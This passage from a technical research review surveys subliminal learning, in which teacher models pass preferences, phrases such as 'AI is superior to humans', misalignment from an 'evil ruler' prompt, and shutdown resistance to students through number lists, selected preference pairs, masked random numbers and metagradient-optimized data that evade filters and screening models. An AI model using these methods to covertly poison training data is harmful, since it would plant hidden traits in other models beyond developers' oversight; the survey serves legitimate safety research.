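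Two of Blank and colleagues' tests support this. Steering OLMo with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had generated with the same traits. When a Qwen2.5-7B teacher had a preference for cats, a student of the same size named cats in 67.7% of its answers, up from 2.0% before training. For students based on four other sizes of Qwen2.5, that rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

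### Prompts that fail to transfer

If the student learns only a vector, a preference should transfer only when the vector is enough to produce it. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals, measuring how often v_teacher made the base model name the animal and how often a trained student named it. In Qwen, the two rates correlated at 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, steering never produced the animal, and none of those preferences transferred. Peacocks were an exception. Steering worked well, but the student had not acquired the preference after two passes over the data, though it had after ten.

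If steering is too strong, the model names the animal whatever the question, which can make this kind of test misleading. In the Llama and OLMo versions, the researchers therefore counted only settings where the model named the animal in fewer than 10% of its answers to negative questions, such as which animal it liked least.

Feng and colleagues later found that two of the preferences that had failed, for frogs and rabbits, transferred strongly in the same Qwen model when they used rank-1 LoRA and a tuned learning rate. Each result comes from one training run. They also counted mentions of the animal in answers to everyday questions instead of one-word answers about a favourite, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, failure to steer seems to predict that a preference will be hard, but not impossible, to transfer.

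A student can also learn a vector without acquiring any recognizable trait, so behavioural tests may miss some of what it has absorbed from its teacher. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors and trained students on 100,000 of their number sequences. Within 1,000 steps, the students' activations had shifted towards those vectors, with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The students' behaviour on ordinary questions changed recognizably only if the vector had a clear meaning, such as happiness or Shakespearean language. Vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang had little effect on the behaviour of either the teacher or the student.

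### Prompted and steered teachers

Hadley and Gultepe report results that are harder to reconcile with the vector account. Using Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they compared students of prompted teachers with students of teachers steered at a single layer. In students of steered teachers, the change in activations closely matched the teacher's vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where they had added it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak, although their preference was at least as strong.

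This comparison alone does not refute Blank and colleagues, because the two groups measured different vectors. Blank and colleagues recorded how the system prompt changes the model's activations on number requests. Hadley and Gultepe recorded how the model's activations on "Tell me about cats" differ from those on the same request about other animals. A student could match the first vector without matching the second.

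Their next test is a more serious problem for the vector account. They froze the student's weights and trained only a single vector on the numbers, starting from zero. Training the vector transferred the preference even more strongly than LoRA did when the numbers came from a steered teacher, but it failed when they came from a prompted one. Morgulis and Hewitt also failed to recover a vector from prompted teachers' data in preliminary experiments.

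A likely reason is that a system prompt changes the activations and attention patterns in every layer, and one vector captures only part of those changes. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that v_student does not account for the whole effect in Qwen. They have good evidence that it accounts for much of the effect, but that evidence comes mostly from Qwen, and the share may be smaller in other models.

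Nief and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the student learned to produce a signal in response to one word, rather than adding the same vector everywhere. In their Qwen student, the preference depended on LoRA's changes at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, mainly in the first half of the layers. When they copied the resulting activations into the untrained model, whose prompt called it ChatGPT, the preference appeared there too. The signal seems vector-like because the copied activations worked at many different positions, though not at the last token before the answer.

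The explanations mostly describe different stages of the same process. Divergence tokens are the places where the teacher's bias changes the data, and a vector is roughly what the student learns from those changes. Entanglement may be one reason why a vector for owls affects digits. The explanations conflict only if we assume that entanglement is necessary, or that a single vector accounts for everything a prompted teacher passes on.

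### Noise in the shared weights

Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the link between animals and numbers has any meaning. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, which would be a learned association. Or the link might be an accident of the model's weights. To find out, they added random noise to each weight matrix W:

W ← W + σ · std(W) · ε

Here ε is a matrix of independent standard normal values. They set σ to 0.10 for Gemma and 0.15 for Llama, the strongest noise at which the models could still follow instructions, and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should blur learned associations but add accidental links that the teacher and student share. Transfer increased in both models, almost doubling in Gemma, while the noise alone barely changed the models' preferences.

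This is evidence for accidental links, but not proof. The noise might have made the models' preferences easier to change by any kind of training. Fine-tuning the noisy models on text that openly praises cats would test this. Hadley and Gultepe note that they ran only one version of the experiment, and that sensitivity to added noise does not show that noise causes the effect in ordinary models.

They also suggest that the teacher acts almost like a random mapping from prompts to numbers, so a tiger-loving teacher's numbers need not resemble a lion-loving teacher's. This seems at odds with Zhao and Zhong's finding that a student's preference for related traits rises along with its preference for the teacher's trait. Both could be true if the student recovers the teacher's vector only approximately, since the vector for tigers is presumably close to the one for lions.

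### Optimizing the teacher's bias

A system prompt is a crude way to give a teacher a bias, because its effect on the teacher's activations is hard to control. Morgulis and Hewitt start from the vector instead, in a method they call subliminal steering. They choose a target text y, which can be one word or a whole sentence, and a set of questions E. With the model's weights frozen, they train a vector v to make the target a likely answer, by minimizing

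L(v) = −E_{e∼E} [ log p_teacher(y | e; v) ]

They add the vector to the residual stream at every token position s, in all layers ℓ except the first and last few:

h_s^(ℓ) ← h_s^(ℓ) + α v

They train the vector with its strength α set to 1. To generate data, they raise α to the largest value at which the teacher still follows the prompt, request 30 random three-digit numbers at a time, and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers for four passes, using rank-8 LoRA and the ordinary loss −E[log p_student(z | x)], where x is a request and z is the teacher's list.

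This procedure optimizes the teacher's bias but still samples the numbers instead of optimizing them. It therefore falls between the basic number experiment and optimizing the training data itself. Morgulis and Hewitt suggest that optimizing the data might transmit targeted behaviour more reliably.

The experiments covered Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini, using nine target animals and eight target phrases, with four random seeds for each target. Each student of a steered teacher was compared with the untrained model, a control student trained on numbers from an unsteered teacher, and the student of a prompted teacher. For animals, the measure was how often the target appeared within the first five tokens of an answer. Steering gave substantially higher rates than prompting in Qwen, the only model in which prompting had worked, and in other models too.

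The phrases included "AI is superior to humans" and "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". Prompting failed to transfer them, even though the system prompt instructed the teacher to answer every query with the phrase. In all four models, steering clearly raised the probability that students assigned to each token of the phrase, but the students seldom produced a full phrase.

Morgulis and Hewitt think this happens because the students' existing beliefs and safety training suppress the phrases. The length of the phrases may explain much of it, though. If a student gave each token of a five-token phrase a probability of 10%, it would produce the whole phrase about once in 100,000 answers. An animal's name needs only one or two tokens, so the same increase per token is far easier to see.

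The test was also somewhat favourable to the method, because the researchers asked the students the same questions they had used to train the vector. A bias that transferred strongly with one seed sometimes transferred weakly or not at all with another.

### The same vector in the student and in the data

Because the experimenters know the teacher's exact vector, they can look for it in the student. For a prompt p and layer ℓ, Morgulis and Hewitt computed the change in the student's activations and compared its average with v:

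Δh^(ℓ)(p) = h_student^(ℓ)(p) − h_base^(ℓ)(p)

s^(ℓ) = cos( E_p [ Δh^(ℓ)(p) ], v )

The students' activations had shifted along v, and the shift was largest in the layers where the experimenters had steered the teacher. When they started steering at a later layer, the peak in the student moved to later layers too. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher's activations instead of adding it, the student's activations generally shifted the opposite way. The shift also appeared on unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of Bulgaria. General damage from fine-tuning on numbers seems unlikely to produce this pattern.

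They then tried to recover the vector from the numbers. They froze the model and trained a new vector, along with its strength and the range of layers where it applied, to predict the teacher's lists. The training used no information about the original vector. The table gives the cosine similarity between the recovered and original vectors, averaged over four seeds.

| Target of the original vector | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3-mini |
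|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine animals, average | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| "AI is superior to humans" | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| "You should never trust experts or authority figures" | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| "Everything is hopeless and the world is going to end" | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Two random vectors with 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so even most of the weaker recoveries are far from chance, though the range is wide. Injecting the recovered vector strongly often made the model state the phrase outright, which might help auditors. But the method assumes that someone made the data by adding one fixed vector across a continuous band of layers.

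So 10,000 lists of numbers can specify a whole sentence fairly precisely, even if a student trained on them hardly ever writes it. Training data can contain far more information about a trait than one would guess from how often the student displays it.

### Why sampled numbers take so many examples

If a few thousand lists can specify a vector, it is puzzling that ordinary transfer needs so much data. Small datasets might contain too little information about the trait, or noise might obscure it. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with known vectors and let each student learn only a vector of its own. Some students trained on the numbers the teacher had written, while others trained to match the teacher's full next-token probabilities on the same lists.

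Students recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists when they had the full probabilities, but fell well short even with tens of thousands when they had only the written numbers. A few hundred lists are therefore enough to identify the trait, at least in this set-up. The written numbers are harder to learn from because each token is a single random draw from the teacher's probabilities.

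The mathematics resembles the first-order argument for students that learn digits from noise. Let Δ_T be the teacher's vector and Δ_S the student's. Near the starting point, a gradient step on N tokens moves the student's vector along

F (Δ_T − Δ_S) − ξ

Here F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly each direction in activation space affects the model's predictions of the numbers, and ξ is the sampling noise, whose covariance is roughly F/N. The first step points along FΔ_T rather than Δ_T, so it is a distorted version of the teacher's vector. Further steps gradually undo the distortion. If λᵢ > 0 is the eigenvalue of F in direction i, and δᵢ and ξᵢ are the parts of Δ_T and ξ in that direction, then after k steps of size η the student has learned

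[ 1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵏ ] · (δᵢ − ξᵢ/λᵢ)

The bracket approaches 1 quickly when λᵢ is large and slowly when λᵢ is small. With η = 1, for example, it reaches 0.99 after seven steps in a direction with λ = 0.5, but takes about 460 steps in one with λ = 0.01. The noise term ξᵢ/λᵢ has a variance of about 1/(Nλᵢ), so the variance is 50 times as large in the slower direction. Training on a fixed dataset therefore picks up more of the teacher's vector at first and mostly noise later.

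Chen and colleagues observed this pattern. With 500 lists, the student's error was lowest after 100 steps and then rose, while with 8,000 lists it kept falling until step 880. Drawing new answers to the same 500 prompts worked as well as adding new prompts, which also suggests that extra data help by averaging out noise.

This may explain why Feng and colleagues got much more transfer from new number sequences than from repeated ones. It is compatible with their own explanation, that regularization favours simple changes, because a low rank or a weight penalty might limit changes in the directions where noise builds up. Nobody has confirmed this for students trained with LoRA. The calculation may also explain why Morgulis and Hewitt recovered their vectors so well from written numbers. They steered their teachers as strongly as the task allowed, whereas Chen and colleagues deliberately kept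 their vectors short. A longer vector is easier to distinguish from the same amount of noise.

### Whether transfer needs Adam or LoRA

Blank and colleagues found that preferences transferred only with LoRA and an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the update to each weight separately. They proposed that the optimizer matters because the gradients from a cat-loving teacher's numbers have a small but consistent component along v_teacher, which has little effect under plain gradient descent. Without per-weight rescaling, a small fraction of LoRA weights with very large gradients dominate the updates.

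One of their own experiments suggests that Adam is not essential. They froze the 10% of weights with the smallest Adam scales and trained the rest at one common rate, which is plain gradient descent on the trained weights. The preference still transferred. Transfer apparently depends on keeping a few weights from dominating.

Experiments with steered teachers gave similar results. Morgulis and Hewitt found that plain gradient descent worked at learning rates of 0.3 to 1, while Adam needed rates below 0.001. Feng and colleagues repeated the steered-teacher experiment for owls, cats and dogs. Their LoRA students acquired the preference about equally at every rank from 1 to 256, and their fully fine-tuned students also acquired it, though less strongly for owls and cats. Amjith and colleagues likewise found that transfer to their vision-language students declined only slightly between ranks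 8 and 256.

Prompted teachers seem to give a weaker signal, so the training settings matter more. Nief and colleagues reported transfer from prompted teachers with plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce it with the same settings. Feng and colleagues obtained transfer with enough new data, so neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer is strictly required. Avoiding both would probably reduce transfer from a prompted teacher, but a developer could not rely on this against someone who had optimized the teacher's bias.

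### The optimizer's memory

Adam also keeps a record of past gradients, which may carry a trait for a while after the teacher's data run out. Its first moment m is a running average of the gradients g,

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

and each update follows this average instead of the latest gradient alone. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, studied what happens to it. Xu trained one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on an owl-biased teacher's numbers and another on the base model's numbers, then continued training both on data without the owl signal.

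At the switch, Xu copied only m from the owl student into the neutral one. This did not immediately change the neutral student's outputs, because a model does not use m to compute them. But as training continued, m began to alter the weights, and the two versions of the neutral student, with and without the copied m, diverged. Copying both the weights and m reproduced almost the entire difference between the owl student and the neutral one, but copying only the weights did not.

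The later data also determined whether the owl signal raised or lowered the preference. Xu constructed three continuations and measured how much the owl numbers had changed the log-likelihood of the owl answer relative to a reference answer. The average effects were −0.66, 0.01 and +0.66. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern with much smaller effects of −0.13, −0.02 and +0.09. Xu designed these continuations using the direction in which the preference would be measured, so they show what is possible rather than typical. With ordinary continuations, which differed only in their random data schedules, the effect was positive in 29 of 42 cases and negative in 13. A calculation that followed the stored difference through the later training predicted the sign in all 42 cases.

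These are short experiments on small models. The Qwen continuations lasted eight updates, and the measure was a change in log-likelihood, not the student's stated favourite animal. At the common setting β = 0.9, a gradient's contribution to the average m halves about every seven steps, so m cannot preserve a trait for long unless the updates write it into the model's weights. Plain gradient descent, which has no m, can also transfer preferences, so the optimizer's memory is one way for a trait to reach the weights but not a necessary one. This memory matters most when a developer removes suspicious data partway through a training run and keeps the optimizer's state, because the next few updates can still strengthen the trait.

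## Selecting existing data that favours a trait

A teacher can pass on a trait without writing any training data. Aden-Ali and colleagues made a student answer in Spanish by training it on selected pairs from existing preference data. They derived their method, logit-linear selection, from a theory of how system prompts and training examples affect a language model. If the theory is right, the selected pairs should also affect students unrelated to the model that scored them, whereas number sequences rarely affect students unrelated to the teacher.

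### Prompts and examples as vectors

The theory treats a language model as a huge table of log-probabilities. Each row is a system prompt s, each column is a user's prompt p together with a response r, and each entry is the log of the probability that the model gives that response. The table is far too large to write down, but the theory assumes that one vector per row and one per column are enough to reconstruct it approximately:

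log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

Here φ(s) is the vector for the system prompt, ψ(p, r) is the vector for the prompt and response, and the brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Syla and Li report that about 10,000 dimensions capture much of the table's structure. φ(s) describes only how the prompt changes the model's outputs, whereas a steering vector is a pattern in the model's activations.

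If ∅ is the empty system prompt, the effect of s is the direction v = φ(s) − φ(∅), and

log Pr(r | p, s) − log Pr(r | p) ≈ ⟨v, ψ(p, r)⟩

For the prompt "You really love owls", the right-hand side is large when the response praises owls. For most other responses it is close to zero, but rarely exactly zero. For example, an answer about income tax might be slightly more probable under the owl prompt for no identifiable reason.

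Fine-tuning on examples (p₁, r₁), …, (pₙ, rₙ) raises the sum of their log-probabilities, which is approximately ⟨φ(∅), Σψ(pᵢ, rᵢ)⟩. The theory assumes that training mostly moves φ(∅), the model's default, and leaves the example vectors ψ(pᵢ, rᵢ) roughly unchanged. The default then moves towards their sum. If that sum leans towards v, the student starts to behave as though it had the system prompt s.

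Weak leanings in individual examples add up, much as the faint features did for image classifiers. Suppose each example vector has length 1, with a component of 0.02 along v and the rest in a random direction. Over 10,000 examples, the components along v add up to 200, while the random parts mostly cancel, leaving a length of about √10,000 = 100. The cosine between the sum and v is then 0.89, compared with 0.02 for each example. With 150 examples, it would be 0.24.

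This account also fits number sequences written by a teacher. The teacher samples r under the prompt s, so the average of log Pr(r | p, s) − log Pr(r | p) over its answers is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative. A teacher's own data therefore favours its prompt on average without any selection, but someone has to select the examples that favour the prompt from existing data.

### The logit-linear score

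For a preference pair with preferred response r⁺ and dispreferred response r⁻, the logit-linear score is

Δ(s) = [log Pr(r⁺ | p, s) − log Pr(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log Pr(r⁺ | p) − log Pr(r⁻ | p)]

The first bracket is the gap between the two responses with the trait prompt, and the second is the gap without it. If these gaps are 2.0 and 1.4, the score is 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6, so the trait prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred response by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

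The score measures how much the gap changes between the two cases, not which response is better. A pair with a gap of 5.0 in both cases scores zero. A pair whose gap moves from −1.0 to −0.2 scores 0.8, even though the "preferred" response is still less likely under the model. In the theory, Δ(s) is approximately ⟨v, ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)⟩, so a high score means the difference between the two responses points towards the trait.

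Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so long responses tend to get scores further from zero. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of discussion slides on the method, lists the remaining steps: divide each score by the length of the response, discard the negative scores, and keep a chosen top fraction. None of this requires training a model or computing a gradient.

One could score ordinary prompt–response data in the same way, by log Pr(r | p, s) − log Pr(r | p). Aden-Ali and colleagues expect this to work less well, because the responses also share a tendency towards some other behaviour, such as being a helpful assistant. In the example with 10,000 vectors, suppose each also had a component of 0.3 along such a common direction. The sum would have a component of 3,000 in that direction and only 200 along v, and its cosine with v would fall to 0.07. Two responses to the same prompt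 probably share much of this common component, so subtracting one vector from the other should remove a lot of it.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested the version of selection for ordinary data as one of several ways to build datasets with unexpected effects on Qwen3-1.7B. They targeted eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Methods from research on subliminal learning, including this one, worked better for preferences than for open-ended behaviours. However, this was a hard test for selection, which relies on adding up weak signals, because the datasets had only about 150 examples. The researchers also did not try to compare the methods fairly, since selection produced one dataset per behaviour while another method searched through thousands.

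### Animals, languages and an evil ruler

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes the main experiments, which used Tulu 2.5, a standard collection of preference pairs for training helpful assistants. OLMo2-7B-Instruct scored the pairs, and the researchers kept the top 10%. They then filtered out examples directly related to the trait, trained students on the rest, and tested the students without a system prompt.

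| Behaviour | Trait prompt given to the selecting model | Filter for overt examples | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal preference | It loves one animal and brings it up in everything | No pairs that mention the animal | How many answers to general questions mention the animal |
| Response language | It is a translator and speaks only one language | English examples only | How many answers to general questions are in that language |
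| Misalignment | It is an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity | No examples directly related to the prompt | How many answers a language model judges to be misaligned |

For the first two behaviours, the researchers asked ten general questions 100 times each. All three behaviours appeared in students. When asked to explain personal budgeting, one student compared large unexpected bills to an elephant in the bushes that could trample the whole plan. Another was asked how it would handle challenges to its authority as ruler of a kingdom, and it recommended punishing dissent and rewriting public narratives.

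The animal and misalignment results on the Stanford slides include students other than the model that selected the data. The language result used OLMo2-7B-Instruct as both selector and student, so it shows a striking hidden effect but not transfer between models.

A separate team has confirmed the transfer. Hu and colleagues had a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, select 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu pairs, once for sycophancy and once for misalignment. They trained five students on each selection:

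- OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, the selecting model itself
- OLMo-3-7B-Instruct
- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct
- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct
- Rnj-1-Instruct

Students trained on the selected pairs showed more of the targeted trait than both the original models and students trained on random pairs from the same source.

How covert the selected data is depends on the trait. A filter can find every mention of an elephant, and an English-only dataset contains no Spanish answers, but no list of words can identify misalignment. Selecting with the evil-ruler prompt might favour pairs in which the preferred response is a little colder or more domineering than the other, and a reader who compared hundreds of them might notice the pattern. Misalignment is the most worrying of the three results, but also the one where we can be least sure that the filter removed everything overt.

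### Why a student unlike the selector might respond

The theory explains transfer between models by assuming that a given prompt p and response r have about the same example vector ψ(p, r) in every model, although each model has its own φ. Training an unrelated student on pairs that lean towards v in the selecting model then moves the student's default towards v too. This raises the probability of every response whose ψ points along v, including "I really love owls!" The student does not have to react to the trait prompt exactly as the selector does.

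Shetty also informally states a theorem about DPO training on the selected pairs. It assumes that the selecting model is close to the student's starting point, that the log-linear approximation holds with fixed example vectors, and that some mild further conditions are met. Under these assumptions, training changes the student's preferences in a way that correlates with the change the trait prompt would have caused, and the correlation does not shrink towards zero. The theorem supports the basic mechanism, but not transfer from an OLMo selector to a Llama or Qwen student, which depends on the further assumption about shared vectors.

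Much of the evidence for the theory comes from Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They built tables of logits with up to 10,000 text fragments as rows and columns based on up to 10,000 continuations. They then computed the tables' singular values, which measure how much each additional dimension contributes to the table. The i-th singular value fell roughly as

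σᵢ ≈ C · i^(−α)

If α is above 1/2, then for any given accuracy, a fixed number of dimensions is enough to approximate the table, however large it grows. If α is below 1/2, the number of dimensions needed for a close enough approximation grows in proportion to the table. Most trained models had an α slightly above 1/2 (0.536 for OLMo-7b), while OLMo-1b had 0.374 before any training, so pretraining seems to create the structure. But with α this close to 1/2, the fixed number of dimensions could still be very large.

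Golowich and colleagues also found that many relations between rows survived when they replaced the continuations with randomly shuffled tokens. If one fragment's row was roughly a combination of several others, roughly the same combination still held for the shuffled tokens. So a prompt affects the probabilities even of text unconnected to it, and this effect is related to its effect on sensible text. This makes it less mysterious that a prompt about owls can bias a list of numbers.

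The evidence for shared example vectors is more indirect. The relations between rows overlapped across different models, but the rows correspond to φ. Contexts could relate to one another in similar ways in two models even if the vectors ψ for the same response were quite different. Transfer between models depends on whether they have similar ψ, which Golowich and colleagues did not test.

If taken literally, the assumption also conflicts with the experiments on cats, dogs and tigers. If every model had the same vector for every response, a Qwen teacher's number lists should have influenced OLMo and Qwen students about equally, but they didn't. Different models' vectors are probably much more similar for ordinary text than for lists of numbers. The models all learned which sentences belong together from similar text, but that text contains little that would lead them to associate the same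 random numbers with owls.

The Stanford slides end with the question of whether low rank or something else explains these effects. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* makes a related point about the steering-vector account, which is that researchers may notice linear structure more than other kinds because it is easy to work with. The same caution applies to the low-rank theory. That theory correctly predicted that selection from ordinary data would work, including on unfamiliar students, which counts in its favour. But a looser theory, in which models simply share many associations between topics and styles, would predict the same thing.

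### Choosing random numbers without a teacher

An experiment from November 2026 used selection on numbers that no model had written. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, took 19,990 requests to continue a list of numbers and filled in the answers with numbers from an ordinary random number generator, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999. They then changed a model's stated favourite animal by choosing which of those numbers to leave out of the training loss:

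1. They trained a student on all the numbers.
2. They estimated how much training on each number would push that student towards naming a target animal, such as the elephant, rather than another animal.
3. They trained a new student from the original model on the same lists, but masked some of the numbers.

The estimate in step 2 is the dot product gₜ · q, where gₜ is the gradient of the loss on number t. The vector q is the gradient of the loss on naming the target animal minus the average of the same gradient for 16 other animals, each scaled to length 1 before the subtraction. If the dot product is positive, a small step that makes the number more probable also favours the target animal.

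Before training, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct named the elephant in 17% of its answers. The table gives the rate after training, averaged over five runs, with different shares of the most anti-elephant numbers masked.

| Share of numbers masked | Students that named the elephant |
|---|---|
| 1% | 22% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 27% | 80% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 90% | 83% |

Masking random numbers instead left the rate between 18% and 21%. Masking the most pro-elephant tenth of the numbers reduced it to 1%. With 27% masked, the same method raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%. It raised the rates for snakes, dragons and orangutans only to between 6% and 8%, and the rate for polar bears hardly changed.

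The effect is spread across many numbers rather than concentrated in a few. Long and Paulo ranked the numbers by their estimated influence, divided them into ten equal groups, and masked one group at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% when they masked the most pro-elephant group to 50% when they masked the most anti-elephant one, as expected if many small effects add up. This contrasts with the finding that a small share of divergence tokens supplies most of the signal in a teacher's numbers.

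The student's preference for elephants comes entirely from the choice of which numbers to train on and whatever connects those numbers to elephants in the student's weights. The numbers are random and contain no trace of a teacher's preference, so someone who read the lists would find nothing, but anyone with access to the training code could see the mask.

The useful numbers differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe with a different random seed or data order. This is fairly direct evidence that number lists don't have shared example vectors, and it fits the view that links between numbers and animals are accidents of a model's weights. The method worked best on models that treat a multi-digit number as a single token.

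When Long and Paulo scored the numbers with the original model instead of the trained student, masking the anti-elephant numbers raised the elephant rate only to about 25% to 28%. They describe the work as preliminary and are unsure why the method works. The method uses gradients from the student itself, so it is closer to optimizing the data for a particular student than logit-linear selection is.

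### Ordinary text that works across model families

Ordinary text can carry a preference much further than numbers can. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), from the LASR Labs research programme, introduced the set-up with filtered everyday answers that Feng and colleagues later used to test regularization. The researchers gave the teacher a favourable view of a target, asked it for short answers, and trained student models from several developers on the filtered answers. The table shows how often students of a Gemma-3-12B teacher named the target when asked for a favourite person, country or religion.

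| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |

Control students almost never named the targets. The two GPT students trained on a larger version of the data, with a random tenth removed, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

Gemma-4-12B, the student from the same family as the teacher, acquired the preference for Reagan least. If the signal depended on similar weights, one would expect this student to acquire the preference more strongly than Llama or Qwen. This is only one comparison, and Gemma-4 did acquire the preference for Catholicism, but the result is hard to reconcile with the pattern in the number experiments.

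Draganov and colleagues also tried 30 public figures, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the teacher and three sizes of Gemma-3 as students. Training increased the students' preference for many of the figures, and for a larger share of them in the larger students. The increase tended to be greater for figures the student already admired, although this pattern was noisy in the largest student. This is roughly what we would expect if Syla and Li are right, because training would then mostly strengthen tendencies the student already has.

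GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, perhaps because a sufficiently well-behaved model won't adopt the role of a Stalin supporter even when told to in its system prompt.

### Shared associations or accidents of the weights

This text may not be subliminal in the same sense as a list of numbers, because it may express associations that exist in the world and that any model would learn. One of the answers in favour of the United Kingdom listed things people forget to buy for a party: "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." An American would have written "trash bags". The link between bin liners and Britain is not peculiar to Gemma's weights. A further filter caught that answer, but thousands of fainter hints of the same kind could remain.

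Draganov and colleagues offer much the same explanation. They suggest that models learn common associations during pretraining that link subtle patterns of wording and framing to the target. Three of their results seem to support this.

The first is the transfer between families. The second is a test in which another model, GPT-5.1-mini, reworded every answer. Averaged over the four main targets, GPT-4.1 students named the target 39% of the time after the rewording, compared with 57% without it. GPT-4.1 Mini students named it 33% of the time after the rewording and 60% without it. Rewording should have removed most of any signal in Gemma's exact choice of tokens, so much of the signal was probably in the content or framing. The drop suggests that the wording carried some of it too.

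Third, the effect was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended. A Gemma-3 student trained on 5,000 answers to very open-ended instructions, such as requests for a story, named Catholicism more than half the time. With 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended instructions, it did so less than 20% of the time. A teacher has much more to choose when it writes a story, including the setting, characters and moral, than when it converts 15°C to Fahrenheit.

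Draganov and colleagues call one of their results confusing, and it is difficult to explain on any account. They used a steering vector instead of a system prompt to give a teacher the favourable view, and they left its text unfiltered. Students usually acquired less of the preference from this text than from the filtered text of a prompted teacher, even though the steered text openly praised the target. If students simply learned associations from the text, open praise should have worked at least as well.

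The objection seems right about where the signal comes from. Students may still learn the same way in both cases, through many small pushes that add up. But the pushes from text about parties and religion seem to point in the same direction in every model, while those from numbers mostly do so only in models with nearly the same weights.

A signal specific to one set of weights can hardly influence unrelated students, but an unrelated model screening the data is also unlikely to recognize it. A signal made of shared associations can influence many kinds of student, and other models could in principle detect it, though in practice it can still be very faint. When Draganov and colleagues told GPT-5.1-mini exactly what to look for, it flagged at most 6% of the already filtered answers, and students trained on the rest still acquired the preferences.

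Logit-linear selection probably draws on both kinds of signal. The trait prompt will favour responses on related topics, which any model would associate with the trait, and also responses that only the selecting model connects with it. Two unrelated models could test this directly by scoring the same pairs with the same trait prompt, to see how often their choices agree. Hu and colleagues have come close to such a test. They took pairs that OLMo had selected for misalignment and used Qwen to recover from them a written prompt about spreading misery and suffering, so for at least some of those pairs, the trait must favour the same response in both models.

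## Generating training data by differentiating through training

Selection is limited to existing examples, but a generator can write new ones. If its developers could calculate how each new text would change a student trained on it, they could steer the generator towards texts with almost any effect. Thrush and colleagues made this calculation with metagradients to put a QR code into GPT-2's weights.

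### Metagradients

A metagradient is the derivative of a trained model's behaviour with respect to a choice made before training. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, write it as

∇_z φ(A(z))

Here z is a list of choices, A is the training procedure that turns them into a model, and φ is any differentiable measurement of that model, such as its loss on a test. To measure how much each training example matters, z can be a list of weights that multiply the examples' losses, all equal to 1 in ordinary training. The derivative of the measurement with respect to one weight estimates how the measurement would change if that example counted slightly more.

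Suppose a model consists of a single number θ, which starts at 0, and it trains on the value 3 and then on the value 1. Each step moves θ a tenth of the way towards the example, multiplied by the example's weight. With both weights at 1, θ moves to 0.3 and then to 0.37. If φ is the final value of θ, the metagradient is 0.27 for the first example and 0.07 for the second. Scoring each example by its effect on the untrained model would give 0.3 and 0.1. Both scores are too high, the first because the second step undoes a tenth of the first example's contribution, and the second because θ has already moved towards 1 by then.

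For a real model, this means working backwards through every training step, which requires the model's state at each one. Storing all these states takes too much memory. Engstrom and colleagues save a few and rerun training to recover the rest, which works as long as training is deterministic. For a run of 1,024 steps, their algorithm could keep roughly 64 states at a time and run the training about three times.

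With standard training settings, the derivatives were often infinite or useless because small changes in the data affected the trained model too erratically. Engstrom and colleagues therefore looked for settings that made the model's response smoother. Widening the network, moving the normalization layers and scaling down the final output all helped, with only a small loss of accuracy.

They then used metagradients to damage an image classifier by optimizing 1,000 of its 40,000 CIFAR-10 training examples. This reduced its test accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier method had reduced it by less than one point. They trained a new network from random weights at every step of the optimization, so the effect did not depend on one set of starting weights. The same examples also reduced the accuracy of a network with standard settings from 92.8% to 82.6%. The attack was not designed to be covert,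 since the altered pictures only had to be valid images and the optimizer could also change their labels.

### Rewards for individual texts

The generator's goal is to write datasets D that maximize the expected value of Φ(A(D)), the measurement of a model trained on D. The obvious method is to generate a dataset, train a model on it, and reward the generator with the value of Φ. But a dataset in the QR-code experiment contained 98,304 texts, and a single score says almost nothing about which of them helped. Their method, the Dataset Policy Gradient, gives every text its own reward:

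rᵢ = ∂Φ(A(w, D)) / ∂wᵢ, evaluated with every weight w equal to 1

One round works as follows:

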